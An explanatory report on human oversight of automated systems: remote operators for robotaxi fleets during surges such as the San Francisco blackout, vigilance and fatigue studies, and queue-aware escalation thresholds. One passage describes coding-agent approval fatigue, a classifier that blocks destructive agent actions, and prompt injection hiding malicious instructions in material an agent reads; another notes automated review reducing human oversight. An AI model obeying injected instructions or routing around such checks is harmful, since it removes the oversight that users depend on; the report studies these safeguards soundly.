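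The shortage is less extreme if each vehicle needs only a short answer. Goodall assumed five minutes per request, so all 19,072 operators working at once could handle the requests from Boston's vehicles in about 40 minutes. But under the same assumptions, only about 2,400 operators would be busy at an average moment, and a staff of that size would need about five hours.

Like Daw and colleagues, Goodall counted disengagements as requests for help for this estimate, and used the 2018 rate for Waymo's cars in California, one every 397 hours of driving. At that rate, a fleet of 3,000 cars would keep one operator busy for less than 40 minutes of each hour, but Waymo had about 70 operators on duty for a fleet of that size in February 2026. Some of them were presumably idle or checking whether cars were clean, but that can hardly explain the whole difference. The figure of 19,072 is therefore probably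 far too low for cars that ask for help as often as Waymo's do. This strengthens Goodall's conclusion that a pool sized for ordinary days could not serve a whole city at once.

### Sending fewer requests

By the end of January, Waymo could mark a region as blacked out. Its cars there get more information about the outage and should send fewer confirmation requests. This addresses the cause of the December surge directly, but it has to remove nearly all the extra requests to work. In the example, if a flag cut the rate from ten requests an hour to five, 54 percent of the machines would still be stopped and the wait would still be 13 minutes. The operators can keep up only when the rate falls to about 2.3 an hour.

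With the flag, Waymo also relies on its software at intersections where it used to seek an operator's confirmation. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that this is reasonable, although the company has not said how many of them an operator had confirmed. If the software is sometimes wrong about a dark signal, fewer confirmations will mean that more of its errors go uncaught.

A flag for blackouts also cannot help with other emergencies. On July 4, 2026, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks show and blocked it for hours, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). The mayor wrote in a letter to the state that the cars were struggling with the crowds before the show, and that by the end they had stopped in travel lanes and trapped the city's shuttle buses. Waymo told Gazetteer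 SF that unplanned road closures had contributed to the congestion and that its roadside crews had worked quickly to clear the cars. The number of requests the cars sent that night is not public, so it is unclear whether they were waiting for operators or were caught in the traffic.

### Acting before the queue forms

Waymo's other early change was an internal alert that goes off when requests about dead signals suddenly increase. The alert would be more useful if it covered every type of request, since the operators' total workload determines how long a car waits. It also helps only if someone can act on it immediately. In December, almost an hour passed between the surge and the suspension of service.

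Koopman told Fortune (2025) that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. He called the episode an "operational management failure" and saw no sign that the cars' software had failed. The timeline partly supports him, because firefighters had moved a car by mid-afternoon and dispatchers were calling the hotline two hours before the surge. But the software also contributed, because the cars followed a rule that made sense only if answers came quickly, and the operations centre had too few people to provide them.

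Zoox's rule applies whatever the cause of a surge. According to its letter to Markey, the company tracks how busy its operators are and, if necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available, brings in more operators or transfers sessions to another centre. The first measure reduces the number of machines that can ask for help. In the example, 58 operators could serve 600 machines making ten requests an hour each with roughly the normal wait, so the example company would have to withdraw 2,400 of its 3,000 machines. That would leave many passengers without a ride, but if the machines stayed in service, the surge would stop almost as many of them in the road.

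Withdrawing cars takes time because each car has to finish its trip and then park or return to a depot, perhaps past more dark signals. The sooner a company starts, the fewer cars will be stuck in the queue when it tries to move them. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back in waves. Its own facilities lost power after it had begun recalling cars, which suggests that a company also needs parking sites that do not depend on the same electricity supply.

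### More operators and a better order

In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argues that the federal government should regulate remote operations and make sure companies have backup operators for a catastrophic failure. She told Axios that the San Francisco blackout was "not an edge case", because California often loses power.

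Her point about how common blackouts are is persuasive, but enough backup for a large surge would be expensive. By the square-root rule, the example fleet would need 266 operators to handle five times its usual requests, and on a normal day they would be idle about four fifths of the time. Keeping trained employees on call would cost less, but they would have to log in within a few minutes, and the company would need another way to limit the queue until they did. Transferring requests to another centre helps only if that centre has spare operators and doesn't already share the same queue.

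Using the same operators better costs less than hiring more. Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor methods for sorting and assigning requests can make delays keep growing beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. Pictures from the blackout showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If five cars are waiting in a line, answering the third one first wastes the operator's effort, because that car cannot move yet and may need help again by the time it can. Answering the front car first could free all five. The operations software therefore has to track which cars are blocking others, instead of treating each request as a separate problem. At the March hearing, Waymo said it had created a triage system for operational problems, but it would not say when it would have the capacity to respond faster.

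### Emergency plans that grow with the fleet

SFMTA wants regulators to require each company to have an emergency plan suited to the size of its fleet. Companies would test these plans in exercises with city agencies and update them as their fleets grow. The city argues that more vehicles create a greater risk to the whole street network. Koopman and Cummings similarly favour extra permit requirements above a certain fleet size.

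A company that grows while keeping the same everyday waiting time also becomes easier to overwhelm, because a larger fleet needs proportionally fewer spare operators, and they are the ones who would absorb a surge. With the staffing levels calculated earlier, a fleet of 300 machines with 8 operators can handle a 60 percent rise in requests. A fleet of 3,000 with 58 can handle 16 percent, and one of 30,000 with 523 can handle less than 5 percent. A larger fleet also strands more vehicles when it is overwhelmed. A plan that worked for a few hundred cars, like Waymo's confirmation rule, needs testing again at each new size.

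Koopman suggested to Axios that Waymo hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials. The drills should include the hotline, which has its own queue that answering the cars faster would not necessarily shorten. Six months before the blackout, during another emergency on June 8, 2025, dispatchers called the hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone, but got no effective response until the mayor sent Waymo a text message.

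## How well people watch and answer

An operator's accuracy and handling time depend on what the operator has been doing, although the cost rule uses a fixed accuracy and the staffing formulas use a fixed average handling time. Someone who has watched uneventful screens for an hour is likely to miss more than someone who has just sat down. An operator who connects to a car on an unfamiliar street needs longer than one who was already looking at the scene.

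### Watching for rare events

Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens. Norman Mackworth began to measure it during the Second World War, because radar operators were missing submarines late in their shifts. In his test, people watched a clock hand that moved in equal steps but occasionally took a double step. Within about half an hour, they were missing more of the double steps.

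*The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) tracked drivers' eyes in a simulator. Drivers who steered for themselves paid more attention to their surroundings as time went on, while those using automation watched the road less. After taking back control, they needed time to recover their awareness of the road and briefly prioritized the speedometer. Remote operators feel no motion and are in no danger, so there is little reason to expect them to do better.

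The most direct study of remote watching is Bogg and Birrell's *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025). Twenty-four people watched between three and nine simulated cars drive around a model of Coventry, England. If a car seemed stuck, they could not help it themselves but assigned it to a separate operator, which kept watching separate from answering. People were most aware of what was happening when they watched five cars, and they monitored best with five to seven.

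The paper's abstract says that people could cope with nine cars for a while "without significant performance degradation", but Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025) reports that performance with nine "dropped considerably". Both could be true, since a noticeable drop among 24 people may not be statistically significant. A company that wants a safe number should plan for five to seven.

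Even that range applies only to short periods with frequent events. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026), each trial lasted 15 minutes and each car made a doubtful stop about once every ten minutes, so somebody watching five cars had a decision to make about every two minutes. If a car in service made an unflagged error once in 1,000 hours, a person watching five would face one every 200 hours, or about once in five weeks of eight-hour shifts. Nobody has shown that people can watch five cars as well when they must wait that long between errors.

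### Too little work and too much

Operators make more mistakes when their workload is very high or very low. *fNIRS, EEG, ECG, and GSR reveal an effect of complex, dynamically changing environments*, a study concerned with control rooms such as those for remotely operated ships, summarises the usual explanation. People under heavy load fixate on one part of the problem and adapt poorly to changes, while people under light load become bored or drowsy and their attention lapses.

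In the Coventry experiment, people who had only three cars to watch tended to make another kind of mistake, sending help to cars that would have moved on without it. The longer a car stood still, the more likely people were to intervene, whether or not it needed help. More than half of all needless interventions came while a car was picking up or dropping off passengers. These stops lasted 45 seconds on average, and people could not see how far along the passengers were.

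Each needless intervention also occupies a second operator. A company might assign each watcher three cars to be safe, then find its remote operators busy with cars that had only stopped for a passenger with a suitcase. Showing watchers the car's doors would probably help more than telling them to be patient.

Overload is easier to produce in a laboratory. In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) had 23 people guide simulated cars through roadworks. Between one and four cars needed help at once, and the operator had two minutes to get them all through. After each round, participants rated their workload on 20-point scales. The researchers also measured how far the cars strayed from the middle of the lane, averaged so that adding cars would not automatically raise the figure.

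| Cars asking at once | Workload rating | Deviation from the middle of the lane |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 100 |
| 2 | 7.8 | 117 |
| 3 | 8.9 | 134 |
| 4 | 9.5 | 125 |

When operators received more requests, they left more of them unresolved, and each car waited longer. They also gave worse guidance to the cars they did help. A queueing formula accounts for the waiting but assumes that the quality of the guidance stays the same.

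The tool operators used to guide the cars affected their workload almost as much as whether they handled one car or four. Colley and colleagues compared drawing a path with the mouse, placing separate points for the car to follow, and choosing one of several paths that the software suggested. On average, participants rated the workload at 9.7 for drawing and 6.1 for choosing. They also kept the car closer to the middle of the lane when they chose a path. Most participants were students in their early twenties with no experience of the job. Trained operators might handle more cars, but they would probably rank the three tools the same way.

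### Understanding a scene

Situation awareness is an operator's grasp of what is going on. Mica Endsley, who gave the term its usual definition, divided it into three levels: noticing the things that matter, understanding what they mean together, and predicting what will happen next. An operator may notice a police officer at once but need several more seconds to work out that the officer is waving traffic into the opposite lane, and that a bus is about to come the other way.

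In the Coventry experiment, people took 13 seconds on average to respond, although they had been watching the cars all along. Full assistance takes longer. *Multimodal Assessment of Mental Workload During Automated Vehicle Remote Assistance* (2025), from the German Aerospace Center, tested 37 people with the technical qualifications that German law requires of a technical supervisor. On average, they took 32 seconds to give a car clearance, 51 seconds to set points for it to follow and 50 seconds to select another route.

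Waymo's "matter of seconds" is much shorter, presumably because many of its requests are single questions about an object or a car's interior. Increasing the time per request in the hypothetical fleet from 30 seconds to 44, the average of the three German tasks, would raise the number of operators needed from 58 to about 82.

The German researchers then added a distraction. While helping a car, people listened to a series of digits and had to say whether each matched the one before it, or the one two places back. They rated their workload higher and did worse at helping the car. A real operator may have to talk to a worried passenger while planning a route, and that conversation uses some of the same memory as the digit task.

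Some scenes are harder to understand than others, however hard the operator concentrates. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, compared a ground vehicle with a drone. Eighteen people watched camera views as up to three other vehicles closed in. On the ground, a hazard could come from eight positions at one height. In the air there were fourteen, spread over three heights. Afterwards people rated their awareness on a questionnaire, which combines three ratings:

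awareness = understanding − (demand on attention − supply of attention)

People felt less aware of the situation and more heavily loaded with the drone than with the ground vehicle. The drone demanded more of their attention and they understood less, though they gave both tasks about as much attention. Telling drone operators to concentrate would therefore do little, but a simpler picture of the airspace might help more. A company can't assume that someone who manages five ground vehicles could manage five drones.

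Wang and colleagues tested a vest that vibrated on the side a hazard was coming from. People rated their awareness higher with the vest and said it was no more tiring to maintain. This held even when the screens were switched off, so people who could see nothing felt more aware than people who could see everything. That odd result suggests caution about the ratings, which other research has linked more to confidence than to accurate knowledge. In real use, a vest could warn only of hazards that the vehicle's software had detected.

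### Agreeing with the machine

An operator in a hurry can save time by accepting the machine's suggestion. The watchers in Coventry saw a short message from each stopped car, such as "Stopped In Congestion", with a further phrase if the car was requesting help. They sent help in 92 percent of the cases where a car requested it and left the car alone in 94 percent of the cases where it did not. The second figure shows how closely they followed the messages, but not how often they overlooked a stuck car that had not requested help, because most of the stops without a request were harmless.

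A coloured border around each video also affected how people responded. It normally turned amber after a car had stood still for ten seconds. In a few cases, Bogg and Birrell left it unchanged, and people intervened more often, including when the car needed nothing. The researchers had expected people to overlook those stops. They think that, at other stops, the amber border had reassured people that the car was aware of its situation. The border stayed unchanged only at a car's final stop of the trial, which may have affected the result. If the researchers' explanation is right, an alert meant to make operators look more closely may persuade some of them that they need not act.

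To measure over-trust properly, a researcher has to include some wrong suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues did so in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), in which 27 radiologists rated scans after seeing what they believed was an AI system's assessment. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 45 percent of the time when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 20 percent of the time when the suggestion was wrong.

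Colley and colleagues found that people work best by choosing a suggested path, but they did not test wrong suggestions in this way. Their finding is good evidence about speed and effort, but weak evidence about what happens when every path on the screen is a bad one. Motional's operators see the car's plan along with the scene, which saves them time but may also lead them to look for reasons to approve it. A possible remedy is to have operators describe the scene before they see the plan, much as radiologists in the Swedish mammography trial first read each scan without the software's marks. This would add a few seconds to each request.

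### Answering on request

Most driverless fleets now rely on operators who answer requests, and research on vigilance supports that choice. Software can monitor a car continuously without getting bored. An operator who receives a request already has a reason to look, and can give one scene full attention instead of dividing it among nine. In *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*, Bogg, Birrell and colleagues (2026) criticise commercial plans for one person to supervise more than 30 vehicles, arguing that fragmented attention makes operators less aware and slower to step in. The Coventry results support this objection if supervising means watching, but it is weaker for a pool whose operators see one car at a time.

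The drawback is that an operator in a pool arrives without context. Someone who has watched a car for the past minute knows that the van ahead has just put on its hazard lights, or that a child ran behind it, but an operator who joins after the car has stopped sees only the van.

Operators in a pool see only what the machine flags, so they cannot catch errors it doesn't flag. People who watch the machine might catch some, but Koopman warns that long inactivity makes watchers complacent and slow to react, so they become less reliable as the machine improves.

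Answering requests does not entirely remove the problem of rare events. Suppose that 99 of every 100 requests concern something harmless, such as an empty bag, and the hundredth concerns a child's toy with the child beside it. The operator is never bored for long, but requests that matter are still rare. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching pictures for targets missed 7 percent of them when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did.

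Average accuracy hides such misses. An operator who approved all 100 requests without looking would be right 99 percent of the time, better than the 97 percent used for the cost rule, but would miss the only request that required a person. A company that measures its operators' accuracy should therefore do so separately for requests where the right answer is to stop, though it may have too few of these to judge anyone fairly. Airport security services have the same problem, so they insert images of fictional weapons into the X-rays of real bags. This keeps threats from becoming too rare and shows which screeners overlook them. A company could test its operators the same way with recorded scenes, as long as no real car was waiting for the answer.

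### Shifts and breaks

The replies to Senator Markey, published together with Interiano's for Aurora, describe how companies try to keep operators alert.

| Company | Working hours | Breaks | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12-hour day or night shifts, three or four days a week | Lunch and further breaks, away from the desk | Fatigue training, time off for fatigue |
| May Mobility | Just under 7 hours of work in a shift of 8¼ hours | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, plus 30 for lunch | Questions about rest and sobriety before each shift |
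| Tesla | 7½ hours of work, at most five days running | Two of 15 minutes, plus 30 for lunch | Software that detects inattention |
| Waymo | Typically 9-hour shifts, some overnight | Operators can log out when tired | Retraining and recertification every six months |

Zoox mentions regular breaks without giving hours. Motional and Nuro do not describe their shifts, although Nuro has a fatigue programme.

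Sessions in the experiments described here lasted from about an hour to two and a half hours, including breaks and questionnaires, so they don't show whether an eight-hour or twelve-hour shift is safe for this job. The German researchers looked for signs of fatigue in people's blinking and eyelids and found no significant change, which they attributed to the short test.

The best evidence comes from other kinds of work. Folkard and Tucker's review of studies of industrial shifts, *Shift Work, Safety and Productivity* (2003), found that safety declines with longer hours on duty and over successive nights. *Rest Breaks and Accident Risk* (2003), by Tucker, Folkard and Macdonald, examined injuries at a car factory where people worked for two hours between breaks, and found that the risk was about twice as high in the last half hour as in the first. Operators at desks do not handle heavy machinery,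 but their attention is unlikely to follow a completely different pattern.

That evidence favours May Mobility's rule, although it can't show that 75 minutes is better than 60 or 90. Tesla's three breaks, if evenly spaced, leave stretches of almost two hours. Aurora's shifts are the hardest to defend, although they allow more days off. A driverless truck on a freeway may need help so seldom that the work is light, but attention is most likely to lapse during light work in the tenth hour of a night shift. Aurora has not published how often its trucks need help.

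Waymo relies on short tasks, and an operator who can leave after any of them doesn't have to struggle on until the next break. But short tasks can still be tiring. In the hypothetical fleet, each of the 58 operators answers about 103 requests an hour, or more than 800 in eight hours. Waymo's recertification every six months can show that an operator knows the rules, but to find out how well the operator still applies them after hundreds of requests, the company would need to compare accuracy at different times in a shift.

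Rules about fatigue also work only if people admit to being tired. Aurora promises not to punish anyone who reports it, and May Mobility does not count taking a tired operator off duty as discipline. Waymo's operators can simply log out. Tesla lets people stop if they report symptoms, but it warns that they may lose their position for being drowsy on the job, which may discourage them from reporting it.

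### Approving what a software agent does

Programmers who use software agents face the same choice between watching and answering. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running programs, originally asked its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving".

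Users approve 93 percent of these prompts, according to Anthropic figures cited in Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*. The approval rate alone does not show how carefully they read. If seven percent of proposed actions were mistakes, a user who caught every mistake would approve 93 percent, and so would a user who rejected seven percent at random. To measure how carefully people read, a researcher would have to slip harmful actions in among the prompts and count how many users refused them.

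Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approval about 20 percent of the time, and that this rose to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. They had stopped checking each action and had begun to intervene when something looked wrong.

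Programmers who use coding agents have moved from answering requests to watching, the opposite of the change in driverless fleets. This makes sense for programmers because they can usually undo a bad edit, unlike a collision. But it brings back the problem of vigilance, since a user whose agent has worked well for an hour has good reason to look at something else. The agent's questions offer some protection. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. But like a driverless car's requests, these questions cover only the doubts that the software detects.

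By August 2026 Anthropic had software handling most routine approvals. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a classifier that checks each action and blocks those that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. When an action is blocked, the agent usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. Users see fewer prompts, and a larger share of those prompts deserve attention. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, agrees that this is better than constant approvals but points out that auto mode would not have prevented the action in 11 percent of the cases under discussion. He worries more about prompt injection, in which somebody hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads.

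### Reviewing twice as much code

In software companies, a second programmer often reviews a change before it goes into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The developers doubled their output, but the number of people available to review the changes did not double. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

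People reviewed more changes after the order, even though the percentage they reviewed fell. For every 100 changes before the order, there were 200 afterwards. The number that people reviewed rose by about half, from 89 to 136, while the number that no person reviewed grew much faster, from 11 to 64.

Code changes written with AI also waited longer for review than changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. Reviewers left more comments on them but did not send them back more often, so the delay does not seem to come from worse code. The researchers think a queue forms because developers write code faster but reviewers do not review it faster. Late in the study, the company shortened the delay by starting to let an AI system review and approve many changes without waiting for a person, much as a driverless fleet that runs short of operators keeps up by asking them for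 help less often.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which suggests that many of the skipped reviews would have found little. But the number of changes doubled, so the number of reversals did too, and developers reverse only the mistakes they notice. A security flaw in one of the 64 changes that nobody read could remain in the product for years.

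## Thresholds that change with backlog, fatigue and experience

The software company lowered its threshold when it let an AI system approve changes because its reviewers had fallen behind. The fixed cost rule cannot produce such a change because it assigns the same cost to every review. That is reasonable while operators have time to spare. Once they are busy, each new request also delays the requests behind it, so the cost of a review rises and the threshold should fall.

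### The cost of joining a queue

Suppose an error counts as a loss of 100, a review as a loss of 2 in operator time, and each minute a request waits for its answer as a loss of 1. One operator takes two minutes per request, is always right, and gets a new request about every four minutes. If no requests are waiting, escalating a case adds a loss of 2 for the review and 2 for the delay, so the system should escalate whenever it is less than 96 percent likely to be right. If ten requests are already waiting, a new one waits 22 minutes for its answer. It also adds two minutes to the wait of each of the roughly ten requests that arrive before the queue empties.

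| Requests already waiting | Review | Its own delay | Delay to later requests | Total | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 2 | 12 | 10 | 24 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 2 | 22 | 20 | 44 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 2 | 42 | 40 | 84 | 0.16 |

With a fixed threshold of 0.96, the system would escalate a case it was 90 percent likely to get right, even with ten requests waiting. Escalating it would prevent an expected loss of 10 but cause an expected loss of 44.

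The example takes the later requests as given, but their number depends on the thresholds the system will use later. In October 2026, Saketos and colleagues solved the full problem for a language model backed by human experts. Each query comes with a confidence level. The system either accepts the model's answer or sends the query to a queue of limited length, and the experts who work through the queue are always right. The best policy escalates when

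cost of an error × (1 − accuracy at this confidence level) > marginal cost of one more query in the queue

or, put as a threshold, when

accuracy at this confidence level < 1 − marginal cost ÷ cost of an error

The marginal cost of escalating a query is the price of the review plus the expected increase in all later costs. The researchers calculate it backwards from the last query, when the only remaining cost is clearing the queue. The threshold falls as the queue grows. It applies to the measured accuracy of each confidence level. Because this accuracy does not always rise with the confidence score, the best policy sometimes escalates one query and accepts another with a lower score.

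Staffing changes the threshold too. One simulation kept the software's accuracy constant and varied the chance that an expert would finish a query before the next one arrived. At 20 percent, the average threshold was 0.27 and the system as a whole gave the right answer 77 percent of the time. At 50 percent, the threshold was 0.57 and 89 percent of answers were right. When the experts finished every query immediately, the threshold was 0.875 and more than 99 percent of answers were right.

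### Estimating accuracy from few reviews

When a system is new, the accuracy of each confidence level is unknown and can be learned only from the queries the system escalates. KL-PBD, the algorithm that Saketos and colleagues propose, therefore deliberately assumes the lowest accuracy for each level that is still reasonably compatible with the reviews so far. A level with no reviews counts as zero percent accurate, so the system escalates queries at that level unless the queue is too long to justify it.

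For a run of 100,000 queries, a level with ten right answers in ten reviews counts as only 25 percent accurate. The estimate rises to 87 percent with a hundred right answers in a hundred reviews, and to almost 99 percent with a thousand in a thousand. A less cautious version, KL-PBD+, uses a smaller safety margin when experts have reviewed a large share of the queries at a level.

The researchers tested both on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (NuminaMath) and questions from medical exams (MedMCQA). A small language model, Qwen3-4B, answered each question 20 times, and the number of matching answers set the confidence level. The simulation assigned a penalty of 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per step for each query in the queue. The queue held at most eight queries, and the expert had a 35 percent chance of finishing one at each step. The table shows how much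 more penalty each method accumulated over 100,000 queries than a policy that knew every accuracy from the start. A value of 1 equals the penalty for one wrong answer.

| Method | GSM8K | NuminaMath | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-PBD | 100 | 424 | 100 |
| KL-PBD+ | 35 | 108 | 40 |
| Plain average of past reviews | 426 | 1,057 | 2,237 |
| Share of matching answers taken as the accuracy | 256 | 232 | 2,579 |
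| Same estimate as KL-PBD+, ignoring the queue | 71 | 4,985 | 5,248 |

Ignoring the queue did little harm on GSM8K, where the model was right about 95 percent of the time and seldom needed an expert. On the other two sets, the cost was about 46 and 130 times that of KL-PBD+. Treating the share of matching answers as the probability that the model was right worked fairly well on NuminaMath and beat the more cautious KL-PBD. It failed on the medical questions, where the model was right only 79 percent of the time even when all 20 answers agreed.

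The "experts" in these tests were answer keys, so they never made mistakes or got tired. The comparison is good evidence that the queue matters when requests are common, but it can't show how much a real operations centre would save.

### What a full queue lets through

If the threshold falls as the backlog grows, the system accepts riskier decisions when operators are busiest. In this model, the system accepts every answer once the queue is full.

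The model also assumes that a given confidence score is equally accurate at all times. In a blackout or at an unannounced road closure, the event that fills the queue can also make the software less reliable. In the earlier example, with twenty requests waiting, the system would keep a case with a score of 0.60 because the expected loss of 40 is less than the loss of 84 from escalating. If decisions with that score were right only one time in ten during the emergency, the expected loss would be 90 and the system should escalate. The system could not detect this drop in accuracy until operators had worked through enough of the queue to reveal it.

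Setting the cost of each type of error accurately helps limit how far a backlog lowers the threshold. If an error costs 10,000 instead of 100, twenty waiting requests lower the threshold only from 0.9996 to 0.9916. The length of the queue should therefore have little effect on whether a car asks an operator about a school bus, but it can affect whether the car asks about a dirty seat. If a company uses one average cost for both, its cars will make dangerous decisions without asking when the queue is long.

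When Saketos and colleagues raised the penalty for waiting a hundredfold in one simulation, the average queue shrank from 2.8 queries to 0.2, but the share of right answers fell from 91 to 81 percent. A manager who tracked only waiting times would have missed the drop in accuracy.

The system in these simulations can only accept or escalate, but many real systems can also decline a case. A bank can hold a payment until the next day, and a hospital robot can leave a delivery to a person. Suppose the penalty is 10 for declining a case and 100 for an error. The threshold for acting alone should then never fall below a 90 percent chance of being right, however long the queue is. The system can escalate doubtful cases while the queue is short and decline them when the queue is long.

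Declining a task can cause harm, as when a patient's question goes unanswered or a car stops in traffic and blocks an ambulance. A company does better to decline work before a trip begins, as Zoox does when it makes fewer robotaxis available because its operators are busy. If a company withdraws a tenth of its machines, the offered load falls by a tenth and the remaining machines can keep a stricter threshold. The company loses fares, but that loss is easier to estimate in money than the harm from an error during an emergency.

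### Operators who tire

A backlog makes each review more burdensome and fatigue makes it less useful, and both lower the threshold. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists read mammograms at workshops. The radiologists correctly cleared 83 percent of healthy scans in the early morning and 72 percent in the late morning.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, a method that plans for this decline. Before each decision, it takes into account the case and how many cases the person has already handled in the session. The simulated person's accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve. With settings from the middle of the range the researchers used for colon tissue images, accuracy starts at 85 percent, peaks near 95 percent after about six cases, and falls to 80 percent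 after 38 cases and 70 percent after 60.

Only cases the person handles add to their fatigue, so each escalation slightly lowers the value of later ones. FALCON learns by trial and error over whole sessions to save the person for cases where their help will matter most. A penalty during training keeps the person's share of the work within limits the developer sets.

The researchers tested FALCON on photographs from 100 categories, which the software alone classified correctly 65 percent of the time. The table gives the combined accuracy of person and software, averaged over every division of the work from all human to all software. The researchers trained each method on the same fatigue pattern they used to test it.

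| Simulated person | FALCON | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Stays accurate | 79.6% | 78.8% |
| Tires normally | 76.9% | 73.1% |
| Tires quickly | 72.4% | 67.4% |

FALCON's advantage grows with fatigue. When the researchers varied the fatigue pattern at random, its lead over the next best method ranged from 0.9 to 3.0 points on four image collections. FALCON also did best when they used a curve from a study of mammogram readers, whose detection rate fell from 78 to 66 percent over 100 readings. But they applied that curve to simulated answers about colon tissue, so no radiologist has worked with the system. The researchers also assumed that every case is equally tiring and that people recover only between sessions. A company could instead give a tired operator a break or send the request to a rested colleague.

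The November 2026 method of Mou and colleagues learns a person's usual pattern and adjusts for recent results, so it does not have to assume a particular curve. Without the recent results, accuracy fell by at most 0.36 percentage points in the main photograph tests, so most of the benefit came from knowing how far the session had progressed. A simpler version with a separate rule for each point in the session did about as well. Recent results helped more when the simulated person had an unexpected lapse, raising accuracy by as much as 0.58 points. A company whose operators tire predictably might therefore get most of the benefit by adjusting the threshold according to the time since the last break.

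For chest X-rays, the researchers simulated a radiologist's working week, using a published study of how trainees' performance changes over each day. The share of cases in which the combined system ranked an X-ray with a given finding above one without it rose from 79.2 to 83.7 percent in the general setting and from 77.4 to 80.7 percent in the emergency department. The gains in a real hospital could be smaller, because the researchers exaggerated the changes in accuracy to make the methods easier to compare.

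Mou and colleagues warn that software takes over more cases when it judges a person unreliable, which reduces human oversight if the software is the one making mistakes. They also warn that employers could use the records of each person's errors to monitor staff. The loss of oversight is worse when fatigue and a backlog coincide, as they would several hours into an emergency, because both lower the threshold. This strengthens the case for a minimum threshold.

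### Learning from interventions

Operators' answers can also reduce the number of later requests. If a company records each scene with the operator's answer and retrains the software on these records, machines may not need help with similar scenes later. But retraining also copies operators' mistakes. A "No" to the question about the Austin school bus would train the software to treat flashing signals as off, so someone should check safety-critical answers before they enter the training data.

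When operators are scarce, the company has to choose which machines they should teach. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, studied robots that share one control program. When a person takes over a robot, the system stores what the robot observed and what the person did, and every robot benefits from the retraining. The researchers judged ways of assigning people to robots by their return on human effort:

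return on human effort = (people ÷ robots) × total reward ÷ (1 + total human time)

In their experiments, each completed task counted as a reward of 1. If 10 people help 100 robots for 200 hours and the robots complete 4,000 tasks, the return is 0.1 × 4,000 ÷ 201, or about 2. If the robots then complete another 4,000 tasks with 50 more hours of help, the return over the whole period rises to about 3.2. The measure counts finished tasks, so a company would have to subtract the cost of accidents separately.

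The method normally sends people first to robots that are stuck, then to those whose software is most uncertain, and then to those likely to get stuck. At the start of training, however, it leaves stuck robots idle and has people teach the ones still moving, because rescuing a robot wastes effort when the shared program is still so poor that the robot will soon fail again. That makes sense in a laboratory, but a company could not leave a car blocking a lane so that its operators could teach other cars.

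In simulations with 100 robots and 10 supervisors, the method achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. The robots were learning to walk on two or four legs or to turn a cube in one hand, and fully trained programs took the place of human supervisors. In a test with four real robot arms and two people, where the task was to push a cube to a target, the advantage was small. Hoque and colleagues suggest that people choose arbitrarily between equally good pushes, which makes the software uncertain even when it needs no help. They assumed that a supervisor can switch between robots without losing any time.

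Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, try to make better use of answers that are wrong in a predictable way. They give the example of a weather model that follows daily changes well but always forecasts too high a temperature. Its forecast may not be worth requesting as it stands, but it could be once the system has learned to subtract the error. On four streams of test data, their method had lower total costs than seven methods that used the answers unchanged. They warn that the answers look less useful than they will become while the system is still learning the correction, and that if it stops asking, it learns nothing more about them. The method deals with numerical forecasts, so it would need adapting for an operator who tends to misjudge the width of a gap.

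Companies have published little about how much their own request rates have fallen. In a letter that appeared with Interiano's, Motional says only that the share of remote interactions about stationary obstacles fell from about 90 percent to 6. The total number of requests could have fallen sharply or stayed the same. Suppose Motional's cars once sent 100 requests over some distance, 90 of them about obstacles. If the other 10 stayed the same, the total would now be about 11. If the total stayed at 100, requests about other things would have risen from 10 to 94. Motional does not say how much retraining on operators' answers contributed to the change. Waymo says in its letter that its requests per mile have fallen "materially" but gives no figure.

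A lower request rate may also save less staff time than expected, because the easy requests are likely to disappear first. In the hypothetical fleet of 3,000 machines, halving the request rate cuts the staff from 58 operators to 30 only if the average handling time stays at 30 seconds. If the remaining requests took 45 seconds on average, the company would need 44 operators.

### Errors that nobody labels

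Operators label only the cases that the system escalates. Retraining on those labels improves the system where its confidence was low, but the mistakes it makes with high confidence never enter the training data. The request rate can therefore fall because the system has become more accurate, or only because it has become more confident.

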